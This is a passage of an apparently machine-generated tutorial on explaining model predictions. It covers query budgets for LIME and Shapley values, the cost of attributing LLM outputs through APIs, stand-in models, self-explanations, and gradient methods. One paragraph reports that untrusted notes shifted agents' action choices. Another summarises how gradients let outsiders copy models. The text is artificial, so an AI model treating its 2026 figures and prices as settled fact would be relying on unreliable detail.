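3. Start with ten queries per unit, or 500, in opposite pairs if the goal is Shapley values. To look for interactions, Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times $n\log_2 n$ masks, which for 50 units is about 560 to 2,260.
4. Repeat the run with five different seeds, and compare the rankings and the signs.
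5. Increase the budget until the differences that matter are clearly larger than the variation between runs.

Suppose the top two sentences score 0.30 and 0.26 on average, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs of 500 queries. A single run will often put them in the wrong order. Random error falls with the square root of the number of queries, so bringing the standard deviation down from $s$ to $s'$ takes

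$$m' = m\left(\frac{s}{s'}\right)^2$$

queries instead of $m$. Getting from 0.04 to 0.01 takes $500 \times 16 = 8{,}000$. If that is too expensive, it is better to report the two sentences as tied.

A ranking that changes between runs is the clearest sign that the budget was too small. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that it was large enough, because every run also gives zeros when all the outputs are the same. This would often happen for the refund text with 100 masks at $p = 0.9$, so it helps to check first that the recorded outputs vary.

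The other warning sign is a low $R^2$ on the 200 test masks. If $R^2$ rises as the budget grows, there were too few queries. If it levels off at a low value, the surrogate is too simple, and one that includes interactions may do better. In Butler and colleagues' tests, the fit of linear surrogates levelled off in this way, while ProxySPEX's fit kept improving.

$R^2$ needs more care with Shapley values. LIME at $p = 0.5$ and Kernel SHAP both give the refund text the coefficients 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but on random masks LIME's surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.67 and Kernel SHAP's has 0.33. They differ because LIME adds a constant of 0.25, while Kernel SHAP has to start from the output for the empty text, which is 0. The lower figure here doesn't mean that the Shapley values are wrong or that the budget was too small.

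Once the runs agree, LIME users should repeat the whole procedure with a different kernel width. If the ranking or the signs change, random error is no longer the cause, and they should report the results for both widths, along with how much of the input each width typically keeps.

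## Explaining a language model reached through an API

The budgets so far apply when each query returns a number. Most people reach the leading language models through an API (application programming interface), a service that takes text from a program, returns the model's reply and charges for every token. Suppose a bank sends such a model a loan application of 50 sentences, about 2,000 tokens, and gets back a short letter refusing the loan. To find out which sentences led to the refusal, the bank can remove some and send the rest. But each query returns a letter instead of a number, and the same prompt gives a different letter each time.

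Estimating $v(S)$ therefore takes two extra steps. The bank samples $K$ letters $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$ from the masked prompt and compares each one with the original letter $y^*$ using some score $s$:

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(Y_k, y^*).$$

The full prompt needs samples too, because its own letters also differ from $y^*$.

### Turning text into a number

The simplest score is 1 if the new letter refuses the loan and 0 if it doesn't. This ignores everything else in the letter, including the reason it gives. Counting shared words has the opposite fault, because the score changes even when the difference in wording doesn't matter. For example, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" differ as strings but make the same recommendation (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, 2025).

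To compare meanings, they turn each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Their published code draws 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to a version with one word replaced by a synonym. It then computes the *energy distance* between the two groups,

$$E = 2\,\bar d(Y,Y') - \bar d(Y,Y) - \bar d(Y',Y'),$$

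where $\bar d$ is the average distance between pairs of answers. The last two terms subtract the variation that each prompt produces anyway. To see whether $E$ could be due to chance, the code shuffles the 80 answers between the groups 500 times. On a clinical note about heart failure, even the five highest-ranked words had no statistically significant effect. With three synonyms per word, a prompt of 100 words takes 12,000 calls.

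The choice of score can reverse the result of a comparison between explanation methods. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write short biographies from lists of facts. Each method picked the facts behind one sentence of the biography. The model then wrote again, once from only those facts and once from all the others. The table shows how much better the first of these new texts preserved the sentence than the second, by three scores.

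| Method | Does the new text imply the sentence? | Embedding similarity | Probability of the original wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained surrogate | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME on sampled text | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Llama's own explanation | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |

String matching picks the facts that share words with the sentence and never queries the model. It ranks last of these four by the first score but highest by the third. Rezaee and colleagues regard the first score as the best because it allows for paraphrase, but it relies on another language model to determine what implies what. The bank must similarly decide whether a letter that refuses the loan for a different reason counts as the same answer.

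### A bill for one explanation

GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price page. The cost estimate below assumes 20 samples per mask and 500 output tokens per call, including any reasoning the model writes before the letter.

| | Remove one sentence at a time | 1,000 random masks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls | 1,000 | 20,000 |
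| Input tokens | 2 million | 40 million |
| Input cost | $16 | $320 |
| Output cost | $20 | $400 |
| Total | $36 | $720 |

The 40 million tokens assume that something of equal length replaces each removed sentence. Deleting half the sentences outright would halve that figure.

Much of the input cost is avoidable because the 20 samples for each mask share a prompt. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store input and $0.40 per million to reuse it soon afterward. If every repeat uses the stored copy, the input for 1,000 masks costs about $35 instead of $320. The output still costs $400, but accepting slower responses can reduce that. OpenAI takes 40 per cent off eligible requests that can wait up to eight hours, and Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists half price on input and output for requests sent in batches.

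Twenty samples don't buy much precision. If the model refuses about half the time, the standard error of the estimated refusal rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.11.$$

The effect of removing a sentence is the difference between two such rates, so its standard error is about 0.16, and only effects above roughly 0.31 are statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. Even if no sentence mattered, two or three of the 50 would exceed that threshold by chance. Reducing the standard error of each rate to 0.02 takes 625 samples per mask, or 31,250 calls for the 50 sentences.

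The bank can do much better with the same 1,000 calls by sending each of 1,000 different random masks once. About 500 of the letters then come from prompts that contain, for example, sentence 7, and about 500 from prompts that don't. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is at most about 0.03, and the bank can reuse the same letters to estimate the effects of all the other sentences. As with LIME at $p = 0.5$, though, the result describes the effect of sentence 7 when about half the application is missing.

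For a fixed number of calls, a linear surrogate gains more from new masks than from repeating old ones. Repeats are cheaper, though, because their prompts are stored. With 20,000 calls, using a new mask every time raises the total cost from about $435 to $720.

### Scoring a fixed answer

Much of this cost comes from generating letters. An alternative is to keep the original letter, place it after each masked prompt, and compute how probable it is there. If the letter consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, then

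$$\log P(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x_S, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

One forward pass gives every term in the sum, because all the tokens are already known. Each mask therefore needs one run instead of 20, and there is no sampling error. The service only has to accept a finished answer and return the probabilities of its tokens, which is a form of grey-box access.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of score to agents, which are language models that choose actions such as sending an email. Each of its 450 tasks had eight pieces of context, such as the user's request, a trusted record or an unverified note. That makes 256 masks per task, few enough to score them all. Sampling 20 actions for each mask instead would have taken 2.3 million calls per model. The exact scores come from models with public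 weights, up to the size of Llama-3.3-70B. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the paper offers only a substitute based on a forced choice between answers, which separated high scores from low ones only on GPT-4o-mini.

These scores can pick up influences that sampling would miss. In one experiment, a note that pointed to a different action lowered the correct action's score by about 1.1, even though the note was labelled untrusted. The scores are sums of log-odds, so for a one-token answer a drop of this size would, for example, reduce a probability of 99 per cent to 97 per cent, a change that 20 samples would rarely reveal. This sensitivity can also make an influence look more important than it is in practice. Labelling the note as trusted lowered the score by almost one unit more, but switching the label changed the action the models produced in only 5.4 per cent of cases.

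The score also depends on wording. If removing a sentence leads the model to write "declined" instead of "refused", the original letter becomes less probable even though the decision is the same. When a model reasons before it answers, the recorded reasoning may already contain the decision, so if it stays in front of the fixed letter, no sentence of the application seems to matter. Omitting the reasoning gives a score for a model that answers without reasoning.

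When its probabilities are available, a language model can supply its own replacements for removed words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability of a response given the whole prompt with its probability when one token is unknown. It calculates the latter by averaging over every token in the vocabulary, weighting each by the probability the model gives it in that position based on the rest of the prompt. This is conditional replacement without the usual second model, but it requires the model's probabilities for every possible token at every position. A 40-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce two million altered prompts. The paper tests the method on seven prompts and eight models, none with more than two billion parameters.

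One of its results shows how to check such an explanation. Given a short text headed "Passage" and a question about it, a small Llama model produced a muddled reply. Part of the word "Passage" had a negative score, meaning that other tokens in its place would have made the reply more probable. One likely replacement changed the word to "Sentence", and with that change the model gave a coherent answer. A single example can't show how often this works, but it tested the explanation against the model's actual behaviour.

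### What providers return in 2026

Shilpika and colleagues note that these probabilities are easy to get from a model running locally but not from one behind a vendor's API. The documentation of the leading models supports this.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide tells developers to remove requests for probabilities unless they have switched off the model's reasoning. Reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but it can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. With one of those three, the bank could ask for a one-word decision and read the probability of "refuse" from a single call per mask. The bank would learn how that model decides without reasoning, which would be of limited use in explaining a refusal by Astra.

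Some services used to let users *prefill* an answer, meaning write its beginning and have the model continue. A user could then hold the first half of a letter fixed and see how masking parts of the prompt changed the rest. If the service also returned next-token probabilities, the user could score a fixed answer one token at a time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that prefilled answers now return an error, and that users can't turn off the models' reasoning.

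Users can't always remove the randomness either. The *temperature* setting controls how random the sampling is, and a temperature of 0 makes a model choose the most probable token nearly every time. But on Amazon's cloud service, the temperature must be 1 or left unset, according to AWS's documentation for *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*. According to OpenAI's guide, developers should omit the setting whenever reasoning is on. Fable 5 also doesn't output embeddings, so comparing its answers by embedding requires another model, and the explanation then depends partly on how that model measures similarity.

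The information an API returns can also change between model versions. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users found that GPT-5.1 returned probabilities while other models in the GPT-5 series rejected requests for them. A bank that based its explanations on these probabilities might have had to rebuild them after an upgrade.

### A smaller model as a stand-in

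If the API doesn't provide the probability of a fixed answer, another model might. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the closed model once, saves its answer, and does everything else on a smaller open model. The open model computes the probability of the saved answer after each masked prompt, and a weighted linear fit turns the results into attributions, as in LIME. The bank would pay for one call and then need only a computer that can run the smaller model.

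Picov and Goru tested this on 50 general-knowledge questions. They marked the five most influential words in each by hand, then compared RoPE-LIME, running on Qwen-8B, with the earlier method gSMILE, which has the closed model (here GPT-4o-mini) write a new answer for every mask. Both methods used 60 masks per question. AUROC, the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, was 0.563 for RoPE-LIME and 0.431 for gSMILE. Random ranking would get 0.5, so RoPE-LIME did slightly better than chance and gSMILE did worse.

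The second test used HotpotQA, a set of questions for which annotators have marked the sentences that support the answer. RoPE-LIME beat leave-one-out at every prompt length. On prompts of 9 to 11 sentences, RoPE-LIME had an F1 score of 0.46 and leave-one-out had 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match with the annotators. However, Picov and Goru tried up to 18 sampling settings for each length and reported the one that scored best on the same questions, while leave-one-out has no sampling settings to tune.

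These experiments don't establish that Qwen-8B's attributions explain GPT-4o-mini. Both tests measure plausibility, meaning agreement with people, and neither measures whether removing the chosen words changes GPT-4o-mini's answer. The comparison with gSMILE also changes both the model and the score, so the difference in results may arise because probabilities work better than sampled text.

Some direct evidence suggests that different models depend on different words in a prompt. Rauba and colleagues ranked the words of a prompt by their effect on seven models and computed the correlation between each pair of rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, −0.07 between GPT-4 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and at most 0.44 for any pair. Some of this disagreement is probably sampling noise, especially on prompts like the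 clinical note, where no word had a clear effect. The models are also old, and the study used few prompts. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that a stand-in depends on the same words as the original model.

Stand-ins are likely to be least reliable when the original model has made a strange mistake, which is when an explanation matters most. In the altered trolley problem, for example, SPEX traced GPT-4o-mini's wrong answer to a combination of four words. A stand-in unaffected by those words would give the wrong answer a low probability under any mask, and its attributions would show what makes the stand-in err rather than why GPT-4o-mini did.

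A stand-in can still be a cheap way to decide what to test. Suppose the bank uses Qwen to pick out four sentences of the loan application. It can then have the original model write 20 letters from the application without those sentences and 20 from those sentences alone. These 40 calls would cost less than $1.50 at the prices above, and the results would come from the original model rather than Qwen.

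### Training a surrogate once

Rezaee and colleagues use one set of queries to train a network that can explain many prompts. They send the target model 20,000 queries and record its responses. A small network then learns to give a low number, called an energy, to a prompt and response that belong together and a high number to mismatched pairs. A second network learns to choose the prompt sentences that keep the energy low for a given sentence of the response. Once trained, the second network explains new prompts without further calls to the target model.

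Their version of LIME uses 1,000 calls per prompt, so the surrogate becomes cheaper after 20 prompts. At the length of the loan application, the training queries would cost $720, as much as explaining a single application with 1,000 masks and 20 samples per mask. That is very cheap for a bank with thousands of similar applications. Rezaee and colleagues describe their surrogates as specific to a task, so the bank would have to train again for other kinds of document. It would presumably also have to do so when the provider changes the model.

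The surrogate learns mainly from complete prompts and the model's responses to them. These data show which sentences tend to go together, but not what the model would have written if a sentence had been missing, so Rezaee and colleagues call their method observational rather than causal. They describe an optional step that queries the model on masked prompts during training, but found it unnecessary on their benchmarks.

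The results from the biography task suggest that much of what the surrogate learns isn't specific to the model. On the score that allows for paraphrase, the surrogate reached 0.108 for Llama and 0.228 for Gemma-2-9B, another open model, while string matching reached 0.060 and 0.180. String matching uses no information about either model, yet it achieved more than half the surrogate's score for Llama and almost four-fifths for Gemma. Biographies written from a list of facts are an easy case for string matching, since each sentence repeats the facts it came from. A loan decision seldom repeats the sentence that caused it, so a surrogate for loan decisions would have to rely on patterns that this task hardly tests.

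The removal tests also cover only Llama and Gemma. For GPT-4o-mini, the one closed model in the study, the evidence is that the surrogate and other language models tend to identify the same sentences as important, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

### Asking the model for its reasons

The cheapest method is to give the model the application and the letter and ask it to score each sentence by its importance. This takes one more call and costs about four cents. The answer usually reads well, but the model need not produce it by the process that produced the letter. Casper and colleagues' warning about such explanations applies here, and Rezaee and colleagues object that this approach relies on the process being checked.

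Their experiment included such self-explanations, with mixed results:

| Who picked the facts | Gap for Llama's biographies | Gap for Gemma's biographies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.066 | 0.143 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.083 | 0.289 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| Trained surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 |

On the scores that allow for paraphrase, again used here, Gemma explained its own biographies better than any other explainer in the table did, which contradicts the paper's statement that the surrogate outperforms self-explanations. Llama explained its own biographies worse than Gemma, Gemini or the surrogate did. If models had reliable special knowledge of why they wrote something, each should explain its own text best, but only Gemma did. By embedding similarity, both models' self-explanations had gaps below zero (−0.099 for Llama and −0.065 for Gemma).

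A method that picks more facts tends to get a larger gap whether or not it picks the right ones, which weakens the gap as a measure. The experiment also tested only two small models from 2024, and it doesn't show how often a current model's stated reasons are the real ones. The task was easy, because an explanation of which facts were copied into a biography has little room for omissions or errors. Asking a model to explain why it refused an applicant, when the real reason was the applicant's surname, would be a much harder test.

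Self-explanations and surrogates can differ sharply. Someone asked GPT-4o-mini a question headed "fuel octane" about what would happen to a Nissan Versa. For one sentence of the answer, the surrogate assigned 88 per cent of the credit to the heading. A GPT-4o model asked to score the prompt's sentences assigned the heading none and the question itself 70 per cent. Deleting the heading and the question in turn, and drawing 20 new answers each time, would show which account fits the model better and would take 40 calls.

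The same approach works for the loan application. If the model's explanation for a refusal is two missed payments, the bank can delete the sentences about them and count how many of 20 new letters are still refusals. If most are, the stated reason wasn't necessary. This test can't reveal an omitted reason, so the bank should also send the application with only the cited sentences. If the model then often approves the loan, something missing from its explanation contributed to the refusal, unless the approvals result from removing most of the application.

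Providers may also restrict questions about the model's reasoning. Anthropic's migration guide mentions a category of declined requests called "reasoning_extraction", and the name suggests that some of these questions will go unanswered.

### More access without the weights

None of these compromises would be necessary if providers returned the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed answer. Each mask would then need one run and no new output. At GPT-6.2 Astra's input price, again assuming 500 tokens for the letter and its reasoning, removing one sentence at a time would cost about $1 instead of $36, and a thousand random masks would cost $20 instead of $720. The provider would not have to release any weights, although it might worry that detailed probabilities help competitors imitate the model.

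The "de facto" white-box access that Casper and colleagues propose goes further, because the provider would run a researcher's own programs on the model. Within the provider's limits, the researcher could compute nearly everything that someone with the weights can, but would have to trust that the provider ran the programs on the model that wrote the letter. Sending the same prompts to the public API and comparing the answers would reveal a crude substitution, but could miss a slightly different version of the model.

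Many explanations would require the provider to share very little information. A backward pass from the refusal gives a rate of change for every number that represents the application inside the model. The provider could combine these rates and return 50 numbers, one for each sentence of the application.

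## Explaining a prediction with gradients

One backward pass would score all the loan application's sentences even if there were 500 instead of 50. The computation this saves over queries is easiest to calculate for an image, because pixel values, unlike words, can change by small amounts.

### Computing every rate at once

With queries alone, the obvious way to estimate a gradient is by *finite differences*. Raise each of the $n$ input values in turn by a small step $\theta$, and compute

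$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\theta,\dots,x_n) - f(x)}{\theta}.$$

This takes $n+1$ queries, one for the original input and one for each changed value. The queries have to return scores, because making one pixel slightly brighter almost never changes the label.

The result is also inexact. The rate may change within the step if $\theta$ is large, and if $\theta$ is small, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers and loses most of their digits. *The Stan Math Library* (Carpenter, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015) puts the precision of finite differences at about $10^{-7}$ at best, whereas ordinary double-precision arithmetic allows roughly $10^{-14}$. The precision is much worse if a service rounds its probabilities to four decimals. For example, if a pixel's rate is 0.01, a step of 0.005 changes the output by 0.00005, which may not show after rounding.

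*Backpropagation*, the standard algorithm for the backward pass, avoids both problems by applying the chain rule to each step of the model's arithmetic. Take the refund classifier's formula, $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, and let $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.4$. (No text contains 0.8 of a sentence, but the formula accepts fractions.) The forward pass computes the sum $s$, the product $u$ and then $f = s - u$. The backward pass starts from $f$ and works towards the inputs:

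| Value | Forward pass | Rate at which $f$ changes with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $f = s - u$ | 0.88 | 1 |
| $s = x_1 + x_2$ | 1.2 | 1 |
| $u = x_1x_2$ | 0.32 | −1 |
| $x_1$ | 0.8 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |

The input $x_1$ affects $f$ through $s$ at a rate of 1 and through $u$ at a rate of $-1$ times $x_2$, or $-0.4$. The total is 0.6. A finite difference gives the same rate, since raising $x_1$ from 0.8 to 0.81 raises $f$ from 0.88 to 0.886.

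The forward and backward passes each go through every step of the arithmetic once, however many inputs there are. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, use the product of $n$ numbers as an example. Multiplying 1,000 numbers takes 999 multiplications. The product's rate of change with respect to each number is the product of the other 999, so computing the 1,000 rates separately would take 998,000 multiplications. A forward and a backward pass together take about 3,000.

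Their survey states the general result, the *cheap gradient principle*. If a program computes $f$ in $T$ elementary operations, then computing both $f$ and its whole gradient takes at most $C \cdot T$ operations. The constant $C$ depends on which elementary operations the program uses, but not on the function or the number of inputs. *Automatic Differentiation in ROOT* (Vassilev, Efremov and Shadura, 2020) gives 4 as an upper bound on $C$.

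That figure counts only operations, but a real program also spends time storing and fetching numbers. Vassilev and colleagues timed gradients for two short formulas with $n$ inputs, for $n$ up to 20,480. Backpropagation was about $n/4$ times as fast as finite differences for a sum and $n/25$ times as fast for a bell curve. Since their finite differences used two runs per input, a gradient took about as long as 8 runs of the sum or 50 of the bell curve. Neural networks usually come closer to the theoretical figure, because they spend most of their time multiplying large matrices, and each multiplication in the forward pass requires only one or two multiplications of the same size in the backward pass.

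For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, estimating the gradient by finite differences takes 150,529 runs of the model, or about 25 minutes at 10 milliseconds per run. If backpropagation takes four times as long as one run, it computes the gradient in 0.04 seconds.

However, one backward pass explains only one output number. The log-probability of a whole letter is a single number, so one pass covers it, but explaining each of the letter's 500 tokens separately takes 500 passes. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how long this takes for models that reason in text about an image. With Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, computing gradients took 2.8 seconds for every ten tokens of reasoning. Reading the model's attention weights, which control how much each position draws on the others, took 0.02 seconds.

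Computing a gradient also takes more memory than an ordinary query. The backward pass in the table used the values 0.8 and 0.4 from the forward pass, so the program had to keep them. An ordinary query can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layers have used them. One of the existing methods that Kang and colleagues tested ran out of memory on long reasoning traces. *Checkpointing* reduces memory use by recomputing some activations instead of storing them. In a network of 100 layers, a program can store every tenth layer's activations and recompute the others in blocks as the backward pass reaches them. It then holds about 20 layers' activations at a time, but the recomputation adds roughly one more forward pass.

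### How much information a gradient contains

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, compared gradients with labels by trying to copy models. They queried an image classifier, then trained a new network to match either its predictions alone or both its predictions and its gradients. For a small convolutional network that recognized MNIST handwritten digits, the copy reached 95 per cent accuracy with 10 gradient queries or 1,000 label queries. For a network of the same design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 label queries.

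For a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, the gradient is the list of weights, so one gradient query reveals the entire model. Milli and colleagues extend this to networks with one hidden layer of *ReLU* neurons, which output 0 when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, such a network is linear and its gradient stays the same. A binary search along a line through the input space can find the points where the gradient changes. If a single neuron switches at such a point, the difference between the gradients on either side gives that neuron's weights, up to a sign that a few more queries can settle.

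With $h$ neurons, the search needs on the order of $h\log h$ gradient queries, regardless of the number of pixels. A search whose queries return only the output needs at least on the order of $h$ times the number of pixels, which is 78,400 for 100 neurons and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

The advantage was smaller for larger networks. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two standard image classifiers, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. When Milli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11, gradients helped very little. Copying a model also doesn't explain its predictions, since someone who has the weights, and therefore a perfect copy, may still not know why the model rejected a loan application.

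These results give a provider a reason not to return raw gradients, since customers could use them to copy the model. Averaging the gradients over noisy versions of the input, a common way to make them look cleaner, made practically no difference to the copying. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, point out that papers on such attacks use "black-box" both for services that return only a label and for those that return a full gradient. Scores for fifty sentences would presumably reveal less than the gradient they are computed from, because they contain far fewer numbers.

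### When the gradient is zero

For the full refund text, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are all 1. The rates for the first two sentences, $1-x_2$ and $1-x_1$, are therefore both 0. The rate for sentence 3 is always 0. The gradient is correct, because slightly weakening one request has no effect while the other is at full strength. But like the leave-one-out scores, it doesn't distinguish the two requests from the irrelevant sentence.

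This is *saturation*, where an input has pushed the output so far that small changes no longer affect it. Classifiers often also saturate because probabilities flatten out near 1. The slope of the usual logistic curve at probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. Taking the gradient of the score before the model converts it to a probability avoids this flattening. It doesn't help with the refund text, which saturates because either request is enough.

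One simple attribution, *gradient times input*, multiplies each rate by the input's value. For the linear model $3x_1 + 2x_2$ at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 5$, it gives 6 and 10, which add up to the output of 16. For the refund text, it gives $0 \times 1 = 0$ for every sentence.

*Integrated gradients*, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published in 2017, takes gradients at many points between a baseline $b$ and the input $x$. The attribution of unit $i$ is

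$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha,$$

which is the average rate along a straight path, multiplied by how far the unit moves. For the refund text, let the baseline be all zeros. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, every sentence has the value $\alpha$, so the rate for sentence 1 is $1-\alpha$ and

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1-0)\int_0^1(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac12.$$

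The calculation for sentence 2 is the same, and sentence 3 gets 0. The attributions add up to 1, which is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property, *completeness*, holds for any model with a suitably smooth output, because adding up the effects of all the small changes along the path gives the total change.

In practice, a program averages over a limited number of points. With 16 points, each at the end of its step, the two requests get 0.469 each instead of 0.5. The total is 0.94 instead of 1, which is a sign that the calculation needs more steps. Each step requires another forward and backward pass.

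The values 1/2, 1/2 and 0 are also the Shapley values, and they come from the same average of $1-p$ over all $p$ from 0 to 1. But this agreement depends on how the formula treats fractions. Consider a second classifier,

$$g(x) = x_1^2 + x_2 - x_1^2x_2.$$

Since $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, the second classifier gives the same output as the first for all eight possible texts, so its Shapley values are the same, but its integrated gradients differ. Along the path, the rate for sentence 1 is $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which averages 1/3, and the rate for sentence 2 is $1-\alpha^2$, which averages 2/3. These attributions depend on how the classifier would respond to a sentence that is only half present, which nobody can give it as input. Both sets of attributions pass the completeness check.

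According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), researchers rely on such properties because one output doesn't determine how to divide the credit among many inputs. The properties are conditions that a good division should meet, but Wang and colleagues warn that they may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful.

### Choosing a baseline

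Integrated gradients also needs the same kind of choice as a black-box method that replaces removed units. Here is how the baseline affects the attributions for the refund text:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sentences | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Every sentence at half strength | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Sentences 2 and 3 only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

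In the second row, the path starts at 1/2. The rate for sentence 1 falls from 1/2 to 0, so it averages 1/4, and the sentence moves by only 1/2, which gives 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. In the third row, sentence 2 is at full strength throughout, so sentence 1 has no effect.

For images, the baseline can hide a feature that the classifier uses. Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, used an all-black baseline to explain a network that recognized clothes. For a picture of trousers, the attributions highlighted the legs. For a dress, they highlighted the bottom middle, where trousers would have a gap. Cai and Wunder conclude that the network distinguishes the two by whether there is a gap between two bright areas. But the gap in the trousers is black, like the baseline, so $x_i - b_i$ is 0 there and the gap gets no attribution. Someone who saw only the explanation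 for the trousers could easily miss that the network uses the gap.

### Estimating gradients from queries

Cai and Wunder's main contribution is GEEX, a method that approximates integrated gradients without access to the internals. It adds random noise to all the pixels at once, queries the model, and repeats this $m$ times. With Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimated gradient is

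$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\bigl(x+\varepsilon^{(k)}\bigr)\,\frac{\varepsilon^{(k)}}{\sigma^2}.$$

A pixel gets a positive rate if the output tends to be higher when the noise brightens that pixel. To imitate integrated gradients, GEEX also places each query at a random point on the path from the baseline to the image.

Every query provides some information about every pixel, so GEEX can use far fewer queries than finite differences. Cai and Wunder used 5,000 per explanation, even for photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, where finite differences would need 268,204. At 10 milliseconds per query, that is 50 seconds instead of 45 minutes. Integrated gradients with 16 steps would take less than a second if each gradient took as long as four runs of the model.

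They tested the explanations on these ImageNet photographs by removing pixels, starting with the highest-scoring, and recording the average fall in the classifier's confidence. A larger fall indicates a better explanation. They replaced the removed pixels with either random noise or values from a blurred copy of the photograph, which was also the baseline.

| Method | Needs gradients | Blurred replacement | Noise replacement |
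| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | yes | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| GEEX | no | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| RISE | no | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| LIME | no | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Random order | no | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| SmoothGrad | yes | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Estimated gradient without a path | no | 0.38 | 0.73 |

RISE hides random parts of the image and scores each pixel by the average output when it is visible. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. When the removed pixels were replaced with blurred ones, SmoothGrad did slightly worse than removing pixels at random, which Cai and Wunder attribute to saturation. It did much better than random when they were replaced with noise, so its score depends heavily on how the test replaces pixels. The blurred replacements probably also favour integrated gradients and GEEX, which use the same blurred copy as their baseline.

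GEEX scored slightly higher than integrated gradients on MNIST and on the pictures of clothes, where the images have only 784 pixels. It fell behind on ImageNet because its estimates get noisier as the number of input values grows, though the gap narrowed with more queries. For ImageNet, Cai and Wunder also had to blur the noise so that neighbouring pixels changed together, which is a soft version of grouping pixels into regions. They acknowledge that this makes the explanations more useful but less correct, since the formula assumes independent noise.

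### Grainy explanations

The simplest white-box explanation of an image classifier, called *saliency*, shows the size of each pixel's rate in the real gradient. It usually looks grainy, with high and low values side by side. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the grain to *max-pooling*, a step that shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Suppose a block contains 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Only the 0.9 affects the output, so the backward pass gives it the whole rate and the other three get 0. If the network averaged the block instead, each value would get a quarter. Untrained networks produced the same pattern, and replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced it, so the grain comes more from the network's design than from what it has learned.

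FORGrad, the remedy Muzellec and colleagues propose, removes all patterns in the gradient finer than a cut-off. The best cut-off depends on the network and the explanation method. They choose it by trying many values on 1,280 images and keeping the one with the highest faithfulness score. To compute that score, they add pixels to a blank image in order of importance, then remove pixels from the full image in the same order. The score is the network's average confidence in the first test minus its average confidence in the second.

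These are the results for ResNet50, another standard classifier, on a separate set of 1,280 images:

| Method | Score before filtering | Score after filtering | Seconds per 100 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 42.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 46.6 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 41.5 |
| RISE (black-box) | 0.41 | not applicable | 626 |

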